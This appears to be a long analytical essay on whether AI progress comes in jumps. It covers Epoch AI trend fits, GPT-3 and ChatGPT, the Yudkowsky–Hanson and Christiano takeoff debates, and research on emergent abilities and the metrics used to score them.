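In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and to other models. The record for other models rose by about 6 points a year, and the record for reasoning models by about 14. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other line, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate. So there may have been a small jump as well as a change of slope, although the uncertainty ranges around the two lines overlap on that date.

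The separate lines also help explain why Epoch's first analysis dated the change to April, five months before o1-preview. The steeper line, extended backwards, meets the flatter one in about February 2024. If a fit requires the two lines to meet, a small jump in September can look like a change of slope several months earlier.

The change in slope soon mattered much more than the jump. The jump opened a gap of 4.7 points above the older trend, and the faster rate would have widened it by about 8 points a year, or about 16 points after two years.

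Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% around October 2024 on Epoch AI's estimate. This support is useful but not fully independent, because companies may train their models for the kinds of tasks that both measures use. The slope may have changed again since. According to Globaia, the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic roughly doubled the rate of progress.

### Measures that start from zero

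This definition is harder to apply to breadth, because it isn't clear what the earlier trend was. AI Impacts excludes measures that go from zero to a positive number. For example, when a company called Xootr made its first scooter, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one. The past rate was zero, so the formula counts this as infinitely many years of progress. Every new product causes a jump like this, so such jumps are almost useless for forecasting.

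A new technology might still start at a high level on a measure that people care about. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability should also raise some broader measure that already has a history. For example, if the first AGI could suddenly transform the economy, people's ability to turn resources into profit should also jump. Researchers who suspect an important jump can therefore check whether a broader measure jumped too.

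Some people told AI Impacts that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in the ability to play a variety of games with the same system. AI Impacts didn't investigate the claim, but it questioned whether anyone had cared enough about this measure to put effort into it. It noted that a measure nobody has worked on can rise suddenly when someone with money takes an interest. Even if AlphaZero was a real discontinuity, one such case among many areas of AI would only slightly raise the chance of others. The jump would also have been in the generality of AlphaZero's method, since each trained network played only one game.

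### Did breadth have a trend before GPT-3?

Researchers had worked on breadth for years before GPT-3, so AI Impacts' doubt about AlphaZero applies less to language models. In 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston trained one network on six language tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and finding names. Later groups trained single networks on more tasks:

| Year | Trained network | Number of tasks |
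|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Collobert and Weston's language network | 6 |
| 2017 | Google's MultiModel, for translation, speech, images and parsing | 8 |
| 2018 | Salesforce's MQAN, for language tasks | 10 |
| 2018 | A DeepMind network for Atari games | 57 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 42 benchmarks |
| 2022 | Gato | 604 |

We can try to calculate the size of GPT-3's jump from these counts. From 2008 to 2018, the record for networks that worked mainly with language rose from 6 tasks to 10, or 0.4 a year. GPT-3 added 32 more in two years. At the earlier rate that would have taken 80 years, so the discontinuity is 78 years. If we assume constant percentage growth instead, it is about 26 years. But if we include the Atari network, GPT-3 didn't set a record.

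These results are too far apart to be useful, mainly because of how tasks are counted. Two Atari games count as two tasks, just as translation and arithmetic do, even though the games are much more alike. GPT-3's 42 benchmarks include several versions of the same kind of task, and the model did badly on some of the benchmarks. By a simple count, Gato would be far broader than GPT-3 because it plays many games.

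A count of tasks also resembles a product feature, the kind of measure on which AI Impacts found the most jumps. AI Impacts distinguished product features, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to a product's purpose or value. Product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. A large jump in the number of tasks a model can do would therefore be less surprising, and less informative, than the same jump in the amount of useful work it can do.

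Benchmarks provide a better trend because they also measure how well a system performs. GLUE (2018) combined nine tests of language understanding into one score, and its harder successor, SuperGLUE (2019), combined eight. Many teams competed to improve their scores on both.

GPT-3 did not produce a jump on SuperGLUE. OpenAI reported an average score of 71.8, while the record at the time was 89.0. But the record-holding model had been trained further on the benchmark's tasks, while GPT-3 saw only a few examples in its prompt.

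GPT-3 made a big advance in in-context learning, but that measure has little history before GPT-2 in 2019, so the case is close to AI Impacts' zero-start exception. The advance was much smaller on the broader measure of what AI systems of any kind could do, since specialised systems still did better on many of the benchmarks GPT-3 was tested on.

The most defensible conclusion is that GPT-3 sharply reduced the work needed to add a task, while the quality of the results improved more gradually. Nobody had tracked that work over time, so we don't know how many years of past progress the reduction equals.

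### ChatGPT and the jump in use

The number of people who use a technology can jump even when the technology has barely changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Five days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

Models closely related to ChatGPT had been available for months before its release. Epoch AI's data dates InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, to January 2022 and GPT-3.5 to March 2022. Developers could use both through OpenAI's programming interface. ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for conversation and offered on a free website that anyone could use without writing code.

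In Epoch's data, the largest single rise in the record score also came before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 scored almost 9 points more than the previous record holder, or about a year of progress at the pre-April 2024 rate. The estimates for both models are very uncertain, so the real gain could have been much smaller. Dating the advance by ChatGPT's popularity would place it more than eight months too late.

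Steady progress can produce a jump in use when it passes a threshold. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the quickest passenger liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly far enough. Language models had also been improving steadily before ChatGPT removed the practical obstacles that had kept most people from trying one.

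AI Impacts gives a reason to expect such jumps to be rare in measures of value. If people expect a large reward for passing a threshold, they will spend more to reach it, until the extra cost offsets much of the gain. This may not have applied to ChatGPT, because few people foresaw the reward. OpenAI presented it as a free research preview, and its popularity surprised the company.

AI Impacts also argues that easy copying can't create a jump in capability by itself. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers in a day, but it usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. ChatGPT could spread quickly, like any website, but most of its early users had no earlier chatbot of similar quality to replace. So their experience of AI jumped in late 2022, even though the models had improved in smaller steps.

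## The argument that generality arrives at a threshold

Past jumps in ships and explosives are a poor guide to general AI if intelligence isn't like other technologies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the critic of Cotra's biological anchors, has long argued that it isn't. His main evidence is that a small biological change gave humans abilities in fields from metalwork to space travel that no other animal has. If AI developers come across a similar change, a system's breadth could rise suddenly after years of steady trends.

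Yudkowsky debated this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on a blog from 2008 and in person in 2011. They argued about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves itself so quickly that within weeks or even hours it is far more capable than anything else in the world. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth enormously, but he thought many AI systems and firms would share in that growth because they would trade with each other and copy each other's improvements.

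### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's argument has four steps:

1. Humans differ little from chimpanzees biologically.
2. That small difference made humans competent in many fields that evolution never selected for.
3. So a small change in the design of a mind can produce a very wide range of abilities.
4. AI developers may come across a change like that.

Few people in the debate deny that the biological difference is small, but they disagree about what it consists of. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky thinks size matters much less than differences in the brain's "algorithms". If he is wrong and size matters most, adding hardware to an AI system might bring unusually large gains. AI Impacts doubts that even this would cause a jump, because developers would notice that hardware was a cheap way to improve their systems and would be using enormous amounts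 of it well before they got near AGI.

Yudkowsky illustrates the second step with a nuclear power plant, in a published 2021 discussion with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects gradual progress. Building the first plant took physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else. None of our distant ancestors needed these subjects, so evolution can't have given us a separate ability for each. Brains that evolution had selected for chipping flint axes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to learn them.

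Hanson attributes most of this gain to culture. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that a person who has learned nothing from others isn't much better than a chimpanzee. He thinks our ancestors became somewhat better at watching and imitating each other and at controlling their hands and voices, until each generation could build on what the last one knew. On this view, humans did cross a threshold, but they did so by accumulating knowledge rather than by becoming far more intelligent as individuals.

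Some evidence for this comes from tests comparing children with chimpanzees. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), summarises the results from Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. At age three, children did slightly worse than chimpanzees on most types of intelligence test, and better only at learning from others. Adult humans beat adult chimpanzees on many of the tests, though not all. McCluskey asks why a big improvement in general intelligence would be so hard to see at age three. One possible answer is that human brains mature slowly, so three is an unfair age for a comparison. Testing adults doesn't settle the matter either, because adult humans have had decades to learn from their culture.

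If Hanson is right about culture, AI may have no equivalent threshold to cross. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed this with Yudkowsky in 2021. Ngo had once found the argument from human evolution fairly convincing, but came to doubt it when he looked into the details. He said that humans had to build their culture from nothing, and would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had been there to teach them. Language models are in roughly that position, since they learn from text that people have written.

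Yudkowsky replied that complicated histories usually contain thresholds, so the history of AI will probably have some, even if culture isn't one of them. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help a forecaster locate them. He also argued that people can't join their brains together to make a bigger one, whereas developers may be able to run more and more of an AI system. Ngo answered that it was hard to make a trained neural network use more computation on a problem.

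That changed with the reasoning models of 2024, which give some idea of how sharp such a threshold might be. The faster rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the small jump that may have come with it, were important, but they looked far smaller than the gap between chimpanzees and people.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano objects to the third step. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he accepts that humans are vastly more useful than chimpanzees at things like science and engineering. But evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for that kind of usefulness. He argues that progress on whatever a process is optimising tends to be continuous, while everything else can change very quickly. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to improve more steadily.

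AI Impacts similarly argues that early humans may not have been far better than other apes at prospering in the short term, which is closer to what evolution rewarded. If they weren't, someone deliberately trying to build a humanlike mind could probably have made one only somewhat worse than ours with a brain the size of a chimpanzee's.

The history of technology offers some support for Christiano's general claim. In AI Impacts' record of past trends, jumps were much more common in product features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to what people wanted from the product.

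Yudkowsky calls Christiano's objection an argument from ignorance. He says Christiano gives a reason why AI might differ from evolution, then goes back to assuming that progress will be smooth without working out what the curve should look like. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it did find a small set of genetic changes that opened up many fields at once, so changes of that kind must exist, and developers could find one too.

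This reply shows only that such a change is possible. A commenter on the forum post *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* thinks there probably were simple changes that would have helped chimpanzees a lot, but says the important question is whether people, who look for improvements on purpose, would overlook changes like these until late in the development of AI. Unlike evolution, which can't copy a good idea from one species to another, a research laboratory can plan ahead and borrow ideas, and it will usually try an easy change that might bring a large gain.

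Neither side has a decisive argument here. The author of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's response, moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff after working through it. (A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.)

### Would a slightly worse system come first?

Even if a change like that exists, Christiano expects weaker versions of a very powerful AI to arrive first and transform the world themselves. He turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which would be obvious because it is several times faster than the world economy has been growing.

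Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near its usual rate until AI suddenly becomes powerful enough to overwhelm everyone. He accepts that a slightly worse system will come first, but thinks it could have 95% of the technology and less than 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aeroplane, but those prototypes didn't fly 80% as fast. AlphaGo borrowed far more from earlier AI than it added, yet it played Go far better than earlier programs.

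AlphaGo supports Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to. Brundage found that much of its lead came from using far more hardware than earlier programs, so a forecaster who considered hardware as well as ideas would have been less surprised. The aeroplane is a better example, because a machine that almost flies is nearly useless as transport.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether "almost general" AI would be of little use or only somewhat less useful than fully general AI. Ngo argued that people can do the parts of a job that an AI system can't, so a system that handles half of a job is already valuable. Yudkowsky agreed that something like this would happen, but if companies use AI mainly to add one ability to a business that people run, he expected only modest effects on the economy until AI no longer needs the people.

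In another discussion that year, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about whether investors would notice a general system in time. Yudkowsky compared general intelligence to a human in a race against a cheetah. A thousand years ago, humans were slower than cheetahs, and they needed much more knowledge before they could build faster vehicles. An investor who cared only about speed would have put money into better cheetahs until very late. In the same way, companies might invest heavily in specialised systems while a general one looked unimpressive. Christiano replied that the relevant question was whether the early general system could already help the people who were improving the specialised ones.

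Language models haven't followed the cheetah story closely. GPT-3 lost to specialised systems on many benchmarks, and general-purpose models still play chess far worse than Stockfish. But companies invested heavily in them because customers wanted a system that could do many things fairly well. If breadth is valuable even at mediocre quality, investors have a reason to fund general systems long before those systems beat specialised ones.

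### AlphaGo Zero and the case for a single algorithm

Another route to the same conclusion starts from simplicity. If intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, researchers might find it in a single step, and the result might be a sudden gain in almost everything. AI Impacts lists three reasons people give for believing this:

- Evolution seems to have found intelligence fairly quickly.
- The kind of thinking that Go requires may be enough for many other intellectual tasks, once a system can also handle a large number of different contexts.
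- Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, may already be the algorithm and need only more hardware and some adjustment.

These reasons don't all lead to the same forecast. If nobody has found the algorithm, its discovery could cause a jump. If researchers already have it, most of the remaining work is gathering enough hardware, which usually produces steadier progress. AI Impacts points out that people have invented many simple things without causing large jumps. Someone who expects intelligence to be an exception needs evidence that it is simpler than all of those inventions.

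In October 2017 Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero, which had just learned Go with one neural network and no human games, provided some relevant evidence. He recalled that Hanson had doubted the importance of "architecture", meaning a system's basic design, compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies. Yet DeepMind, a single laboratory, had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and built a stronger program with a simpler design. Yudkowsky also noted that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any person, without a program redesigning itself.

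He accepted that AlphaGo Zero wasn't a general AI, and that Go is unusual because a program can learn it entirely by playing against itself. But he thought Hanson's view should have predicted slower progress and a more complicated system even for Go.

Hanson replied that computer scientists had long had simple tools that work on many problems, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. His claim was about systems that can do almost everything an economy needs, and experience with software suggested that such systems combine many tools in complicated ways. One program that relied mainly on a single tool couldn't disprove that. Better evidence, he argued, would come from how complicated the strongest broad systems are, starting with the human brain and then artificial systems as people build them.

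Hanson was right that a Go program could say little about breadth.

 

The number of practice games can support either Hanson or Yudkowsky, depending on the comparison. AlphaGo Zero played about a hundred times as many games as Lee Sedol had in his life, which makes it look like a slow learner. But Lee also learned from centuries of other people's play. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay estimated that all the Go players in history had played about 5 trillion games, roughly a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero needed. The estimate is very rough, and other commenters objected that players also learn by solving problems and discussing games. It still shows how much of a human expert's skill is inherited knowledge, as Hanson argued, and how quickly a program could replace that knowledge in Go, as Yudkowsky argued.

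### What language models add

Language models are the broad artificial systems that Hanson was waiting for, and their design is surprisingly simple. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, reread Yudkowsky's essay after GPT-3 came out and commented that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI had taken a standard transformer, added a lot of compute and beaten many specialised methods without fine-tuning. A year later it got much better results, mostly by making the model bigger. Kokotajlo acknowledged that GPT-3 didn't hold the record on many individual tasks. A year after that comment, he estimated that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of its competitors.

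This is a problem for Hanson's idea that intelligence consists mainly of many specialised tools. GPT-3 may have formed specialised parts during training, but its designers didn't have to build separate modules for translation or law.

The same models are also a problem for Yudkowsky, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing and their training takes far more computing power than he thought necessary. He had played down the importance of both. During the debate he guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's.

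In 2021, Yudkowsky described GPT-3's breadth as "weirdly shallow". He thought gradient descent could memorise simple patterns across a huge range of subjects without finding the deeper ability that makes people general. To test this view, Ngo asked him whether AI would become better at scientific research than people at the 10th percentile of intelligence before it reached AGI. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't, and that AI without much general intelligence would do worse than even those people. He counted only new discoveries, since a system could discuss science fluently by repackaging arguments it had read.

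The mathematical results that companies reported in 2026 look like such discoveries, if they hold up, but the same generation of models still couldn't meet Epoch AI's standard for its employees. This combination fits poorly with Yudkowsky's prediction. He could reply that the models now have some of the deeper ability, but if so, they seem to have acquired it without an obvious jump in the broad measures.

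### Scoring the debate

The 2023 post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* tried to work out who had made better predictions. It reviewed about 700 pages of the debate and related writing from 2008 to 2013 and picked out claims on which strong evidence had since appeared. For each claim, it asked whose view would have made the outcome more surprising.

| Question | Better prediction | An objection or complication |
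|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky: no | Cyc still has customers |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky: yes | Both men were very unsure about dates |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Hanson: yes | Companies usually train new language models from scratch |
| Do improvements to one AI project help others? | Hanson: yes | Yudkowsky may have meant changes an AI makes to its own thinking |
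| Do algorithms matter much more than compute? | Hanson: no | Many uses of compute depended on new algorithms |
| Does good design matter more than human knowledge? | Undecided | AlphaGo Zero and language models suggest different answers |
| Do simple designs generalise widely? | Undecided | It is unclear that Yudkowsky predicted this at the time |

The author concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. That is a fair reading of the table, but his lead depends on counting the questions about sharing knowledge and sharing improvements separately. The two are closely related, and counting them as one would produce a tie.

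The verdict on compute has the most evidence. The author estimates that from 2012 to 2020 the compute in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition by a factor of 44. One commenter objected that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer than from modern chips. In later experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. This weakens the objection, because researchers with the paper but only 2008 hardware would have missed much of the benefit.

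The question about simple designs matters most for breadth, and it is the hardest to score. Yudkowsky later recalled arguing that people can design cars without a special part of the brain for it, and he considered GPT-3 strong support for his side. The author searched the debate for the car example and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky did write that a system with roughly human ability in a field like biology research would probably be able to learn many other jobs, but this isn't a prediction that its design would be simple.

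Another commenter divided the credit differently, giving Yudkowsky a clear advantage on short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson a clear advantage on compute, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output. This is more useful than naming a single winner, because Yudkowsky better predicted how general one system could be while Hanson better predicted how companies would build it. Neither result settles the main question of whether foom will happen.

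### A different kind of system

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano has replaced Hanson as the leading defender of gradual progress. One reason is that Hanson expected copies of human brains to come first, which now looks unlikely. Supporters of a threshold can now accept that language models improve steadily and argue that the jump will come from something else.

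Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he had ideas about how to reach AGI that went beyond making existing networks larger. He and Nate Soares published their wider warning about superhuman AI in a 2025 book for the public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Also in 2025, the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that the jump would come from a different kind of system than today's language models. On a view like his, a smooth trend in language models is weak evidence about what comes next, just as steady progress in chess engines was little help in forecasting GPT-3.

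Christiano's main answer is that a promising new method would attract money and researchers before it could transform the world. He and Yudkowsky applied this idea to EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky initially thought the program might refute Christiano's view. By one estimate, EfficientZero needed about a quarter as much practice as an efficient version of MuZero. Christiano didn't find this very surprising, because he guessed that the two previous years had brought roughly fourfold and twofold gains, and few people were working on the problem.

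Yudkowsky replied that the decisive step towards AGI might also come from an area that few people had worked on. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected any research close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than language modelling was in 2021.

### What would count against each side

Steady progress is evidence against a threshold, but each year of it counts for only a little. Suppose someone gives the two views equal chances. If the threshold view is right, there is a 10% chance of a jump each year, and if it is wrong, there is none. After five years without a jump, the probability that the threshold view is right is:

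(0.5 × 0.9⁵) / (0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5) = 37%

These numbers are invented, but they show why years of smooth trends needn't change Yudkowsky's mind. He would have much more reason to change it if AI systems reached the breadth of skilled professionals in small steps, with each new model taking over a somewhat larger share of research. A four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling would also be strong evidence for Christiano's view.

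Hanson has said that evidence of important design differences between human brains and those of other primates would influence him, as would examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system. In 2021, Christiano named a more immediate test, which was whether a clever idea in an area with few researchers would lead to a big practical use of AI. The larger the use and the fewer the researchers, the more seriously it would challenge his view. For example, he would have been really surprised if EfficientZero had turned out to be crucial to making robots work, because much larger and better-funded teams were already trying to do that.

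## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Developers often train the same kind of language model at many sizes, so researchers can look for thresholds without relying on comparisons between humans and chimpanzees. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". A forecaster could not have predicted such an ability by extending the trend in smaller models' scores.

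People also use "emergent" to describe abilities that nobody specifically trained a model to have. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) separates claims about such abilities from claims about sharp improvement. These abilities can improve slowly, so each kind of claim needs its own evidence.

### Arithmetic and exam questions

One of Wei's examples comes from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. The task is to add or subtract three-digit numbers or multiply two-digit ones. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion weights. In LaMDA, a family of models from Google, scores rose sharply at 68 billion weights and about five times as much training compute, so the threshold depends on more than the task.

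Another example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. Versions of Chinchilla and Gopher with about 7 billion weights scored around that level, while the full Chinchilla scored 67.5% and the full Gopher about 60%.

Wei and colleagues had no Chinchilla model between the 7-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions, and training the larger one took roughly 66 times as much compute. The score could have jumped at one point in that range or climbed steadily through it.

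A third case shows how a flat trend can mislead experts. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design, but with 540 billion weights and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

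Factors other than size also matter. A PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, even though it was smaller than either and trained with less compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. They start from the scaling laws for loss, which suggest that a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with size. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, then:

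Chance that the whole answer is right = p^L

Average number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 20 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4 |
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

Raising the accuracy per token from 80% to 90% adds only 11 percentage points to the success rate, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds about 70. A researcher who gives credit only for perfect answers will therefore see a long flat stretch and then a steep rise, while one who counts wrong tokens will see steady improvement. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues accept is untrue, but it reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

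A small test makes the flat stretch look even flatter. A model that gets 1.2% of answers right has a 55% chance of getting none right on a test of 50 questions, and a researcher who saw that zero might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation by having four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only perfect answers counted, scores on the longer answers rose suddenly with model size. The researchers then counted the tokens they would have to add, delete or replace to correct the same outputs. The models improved smoothly with size on this measure. On a larger test, even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than chance would predict.

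They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had identified on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the correct answer exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other tasks used the same two rules.

In a final experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues created "emergent" abilities on purpose. They trained image-recognition networks of increasing size, whose accuracy on single images rose steadily. When they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly, the scores rose sharply instead. This shows that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that one did so in every case Wei reported. Schaeffer and colleagues state that language models may still have emergent abilities and that their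 argument covers only some of the published claims.

### When the whole answer has to be right

The strict scoring rule is right for some tasks. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit may go to the wrong account. If a model's success rate on such a task rises from 12% to 82%, that matters to its users, even if its accuracy per token improved smoothly. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that has to complete 100 steps and can't correct its mistakes. Raising its reliability per step from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of finishing from 37% to 90%.

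A forecaster who had measured accuracy per token or step could have predicted these gains, much as OpenAI extrapolated GPT-4's programming score from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues define emergent abilities by their sharpness and unpredictability, but an ability can have one of these features without the other.

### Thresholds under smoother scoring

The formula can't explain a jump when the answer is a single letter, as on MMLU, because L is then 1 and the chance of a perfect answer is just p. Wei and colleagues had already raised this point, since several of their emergent tasks were multiple-choice.

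They had also measured loss on six BIG-bench tasks. On all six, the loss on the correct answer fell at model sizes where the ordinary score was still near chance. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the wrong answers fell as well. The larger models had become less extreme in their probabilities without getting better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, so the results on those tasks support Schaeffer's side less than they seem to.

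For example, suppose a small model answers two-option questions by assigning 90% probability to one option at random. Its average loss is 1.20, where the loss on each question is −log p and p is the probability assigned to the correct option. A larger model that assigns 50% to each option has an average loss of 0.69, but both models would pick the correct option half the time.

The Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities, has the same problem. Schaeffer and colleagues used it to show that LaMDA's sudden gains on multiple-choice tasks looked gradual under a smoother metric. But in the example above, the Brier score would also improve with no gain in knowledge, so some of LaMDA's smooth progress may have come from becoming less overconfident.

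*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides the best evidence that some thresholds remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same pre-training loss got similar scores, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on.

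On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, models stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. The four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, the school maths problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. For the two exam benchmarks, Du and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. The turning point remained on both measures. Before that point, the Brier score improved but was no better than that of a model assigning 25% probability to every option.

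Most of this evidence comes from three large training runs, because 28 smaller models never scored far above chance on the four benchmarks. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this collection of text and this way of dividing it into tokens. Scores rose gradually once they were above chance, so the slope changed without a jump, but anyone who extrapolated from the flat part would still have underestimated later scores.

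Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists didn't think the mirage paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as disputed. The evidence suggests that how answers are scored explains the jumps in arithmetic well but those on multiple-choice exams poorly.

### Two models of the same size can differ

Most studies of emergence use one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many at each size, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

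At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Suppose the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A laboratory that trains one model at each size might easily get two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability appears suddenly between the second and third sizes. Another laboratory using different seeds could find a different threshold.

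These results partly support both sides of the dispute. The jumps are real in the sense that an individual model either learns the skill or doesn't, and the two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues scored the runs by loss. But the chance of success changes smoothly over much of the range. There was also a minimum size. No run with fewer than three layers succeeded, for example, and most runs failed until the models were larger than the minimum.

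Zhao and colleagues found the same split on MMLU. They took a model with 500 million weights, randomly reset its last layers 80 times, and trained each version further on news articles mixed with 10% exam questions. Some versions scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format, while others scored 25% or more. A version of the model three times as large consistently reached about 25% or better. The sudden step was learning to answer a multiple-choice question at all, a much smaller achievement than learning law or medicine.

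Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models to find out why abilities appear suddenly. They studied models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten training runs for each size. A transformer has many "attention heads", each with its own pattern for how much each earlier token counts towards the next prediction. In one task, a sequence begins to repeat itself and the model has to supply the next token.

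In a typical run, the probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply. The timing varied between runs, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights, and larger models learned earlier on average. The rise happened as useful attention patterns formed, such as one head attending to the previous token and another finding a token to copy. Inserting the new patterns into a copy of the model saved just before the rise recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the patterns caused the improvement, at least in small models doing simple tasks.

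Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether their models vary as much between training runs, since a company can't afford to train its largest model 80 times. A forecast of whether the next model will have a certain ability should therefore be a probability, even if the forecaster knows exactly how large the model will be.

### Predicting a gain before it happens

If an ability depends on parts that form earlier, researchers may be able to forecast it by watching for those parts. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this on 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Howe recorded when each model formed a head that attends to the previous token, and used this to forecast when the model would develop "induction", the ability to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

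The models learned induction in almost the same order as they formed the head, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The warning typically came 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. Howe then built an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons. In that language, the simple signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the model had no way to learn induction, while a stricter signal that combined several parts of the mechanism gave none.

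The result comes from one researcher's preprint, and the method works only when someone already understands how an ability develops. No one has a list of the internal parts a model needs to plan a research project, for example. The warning also comes during training, which may help a developer decide whether to stop a run but is too late for someone forecasting several years ahead.

Developers could use fine-tuning to learn earlier which abilities are close to appearing. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on a task that usually only larger models can do. Smaller models then gained the ability, which suggests that they had the capacity for the task but had seen too few examples of it.

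Forecasters may also do better by predicting a range of scores rather than a single score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) studies what benchmark score developers can expect to reach, with high probability, by further training a model that was pre-trained on a given budget. Models with similar pre-training budgets can differ a lot in how well they reason or follow instructions, partly because developers choose different data and train the models differently after pre-training.

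### How sudden abilities add up

Even if every ability appeared suddenly, the range of tasks models can do could still grow steadily. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and a model fails each one completely until its training compute reaches that task's threshold, then solves it. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 10²⁰ and 10²⁴ operations on a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in compute adds 25 tasks. If instead 60 of the tasks share a threshold of 3 × 10²² operations and only the other 40 are spread evenly, models gain those 60 tasks all at once when they reach that threshold.

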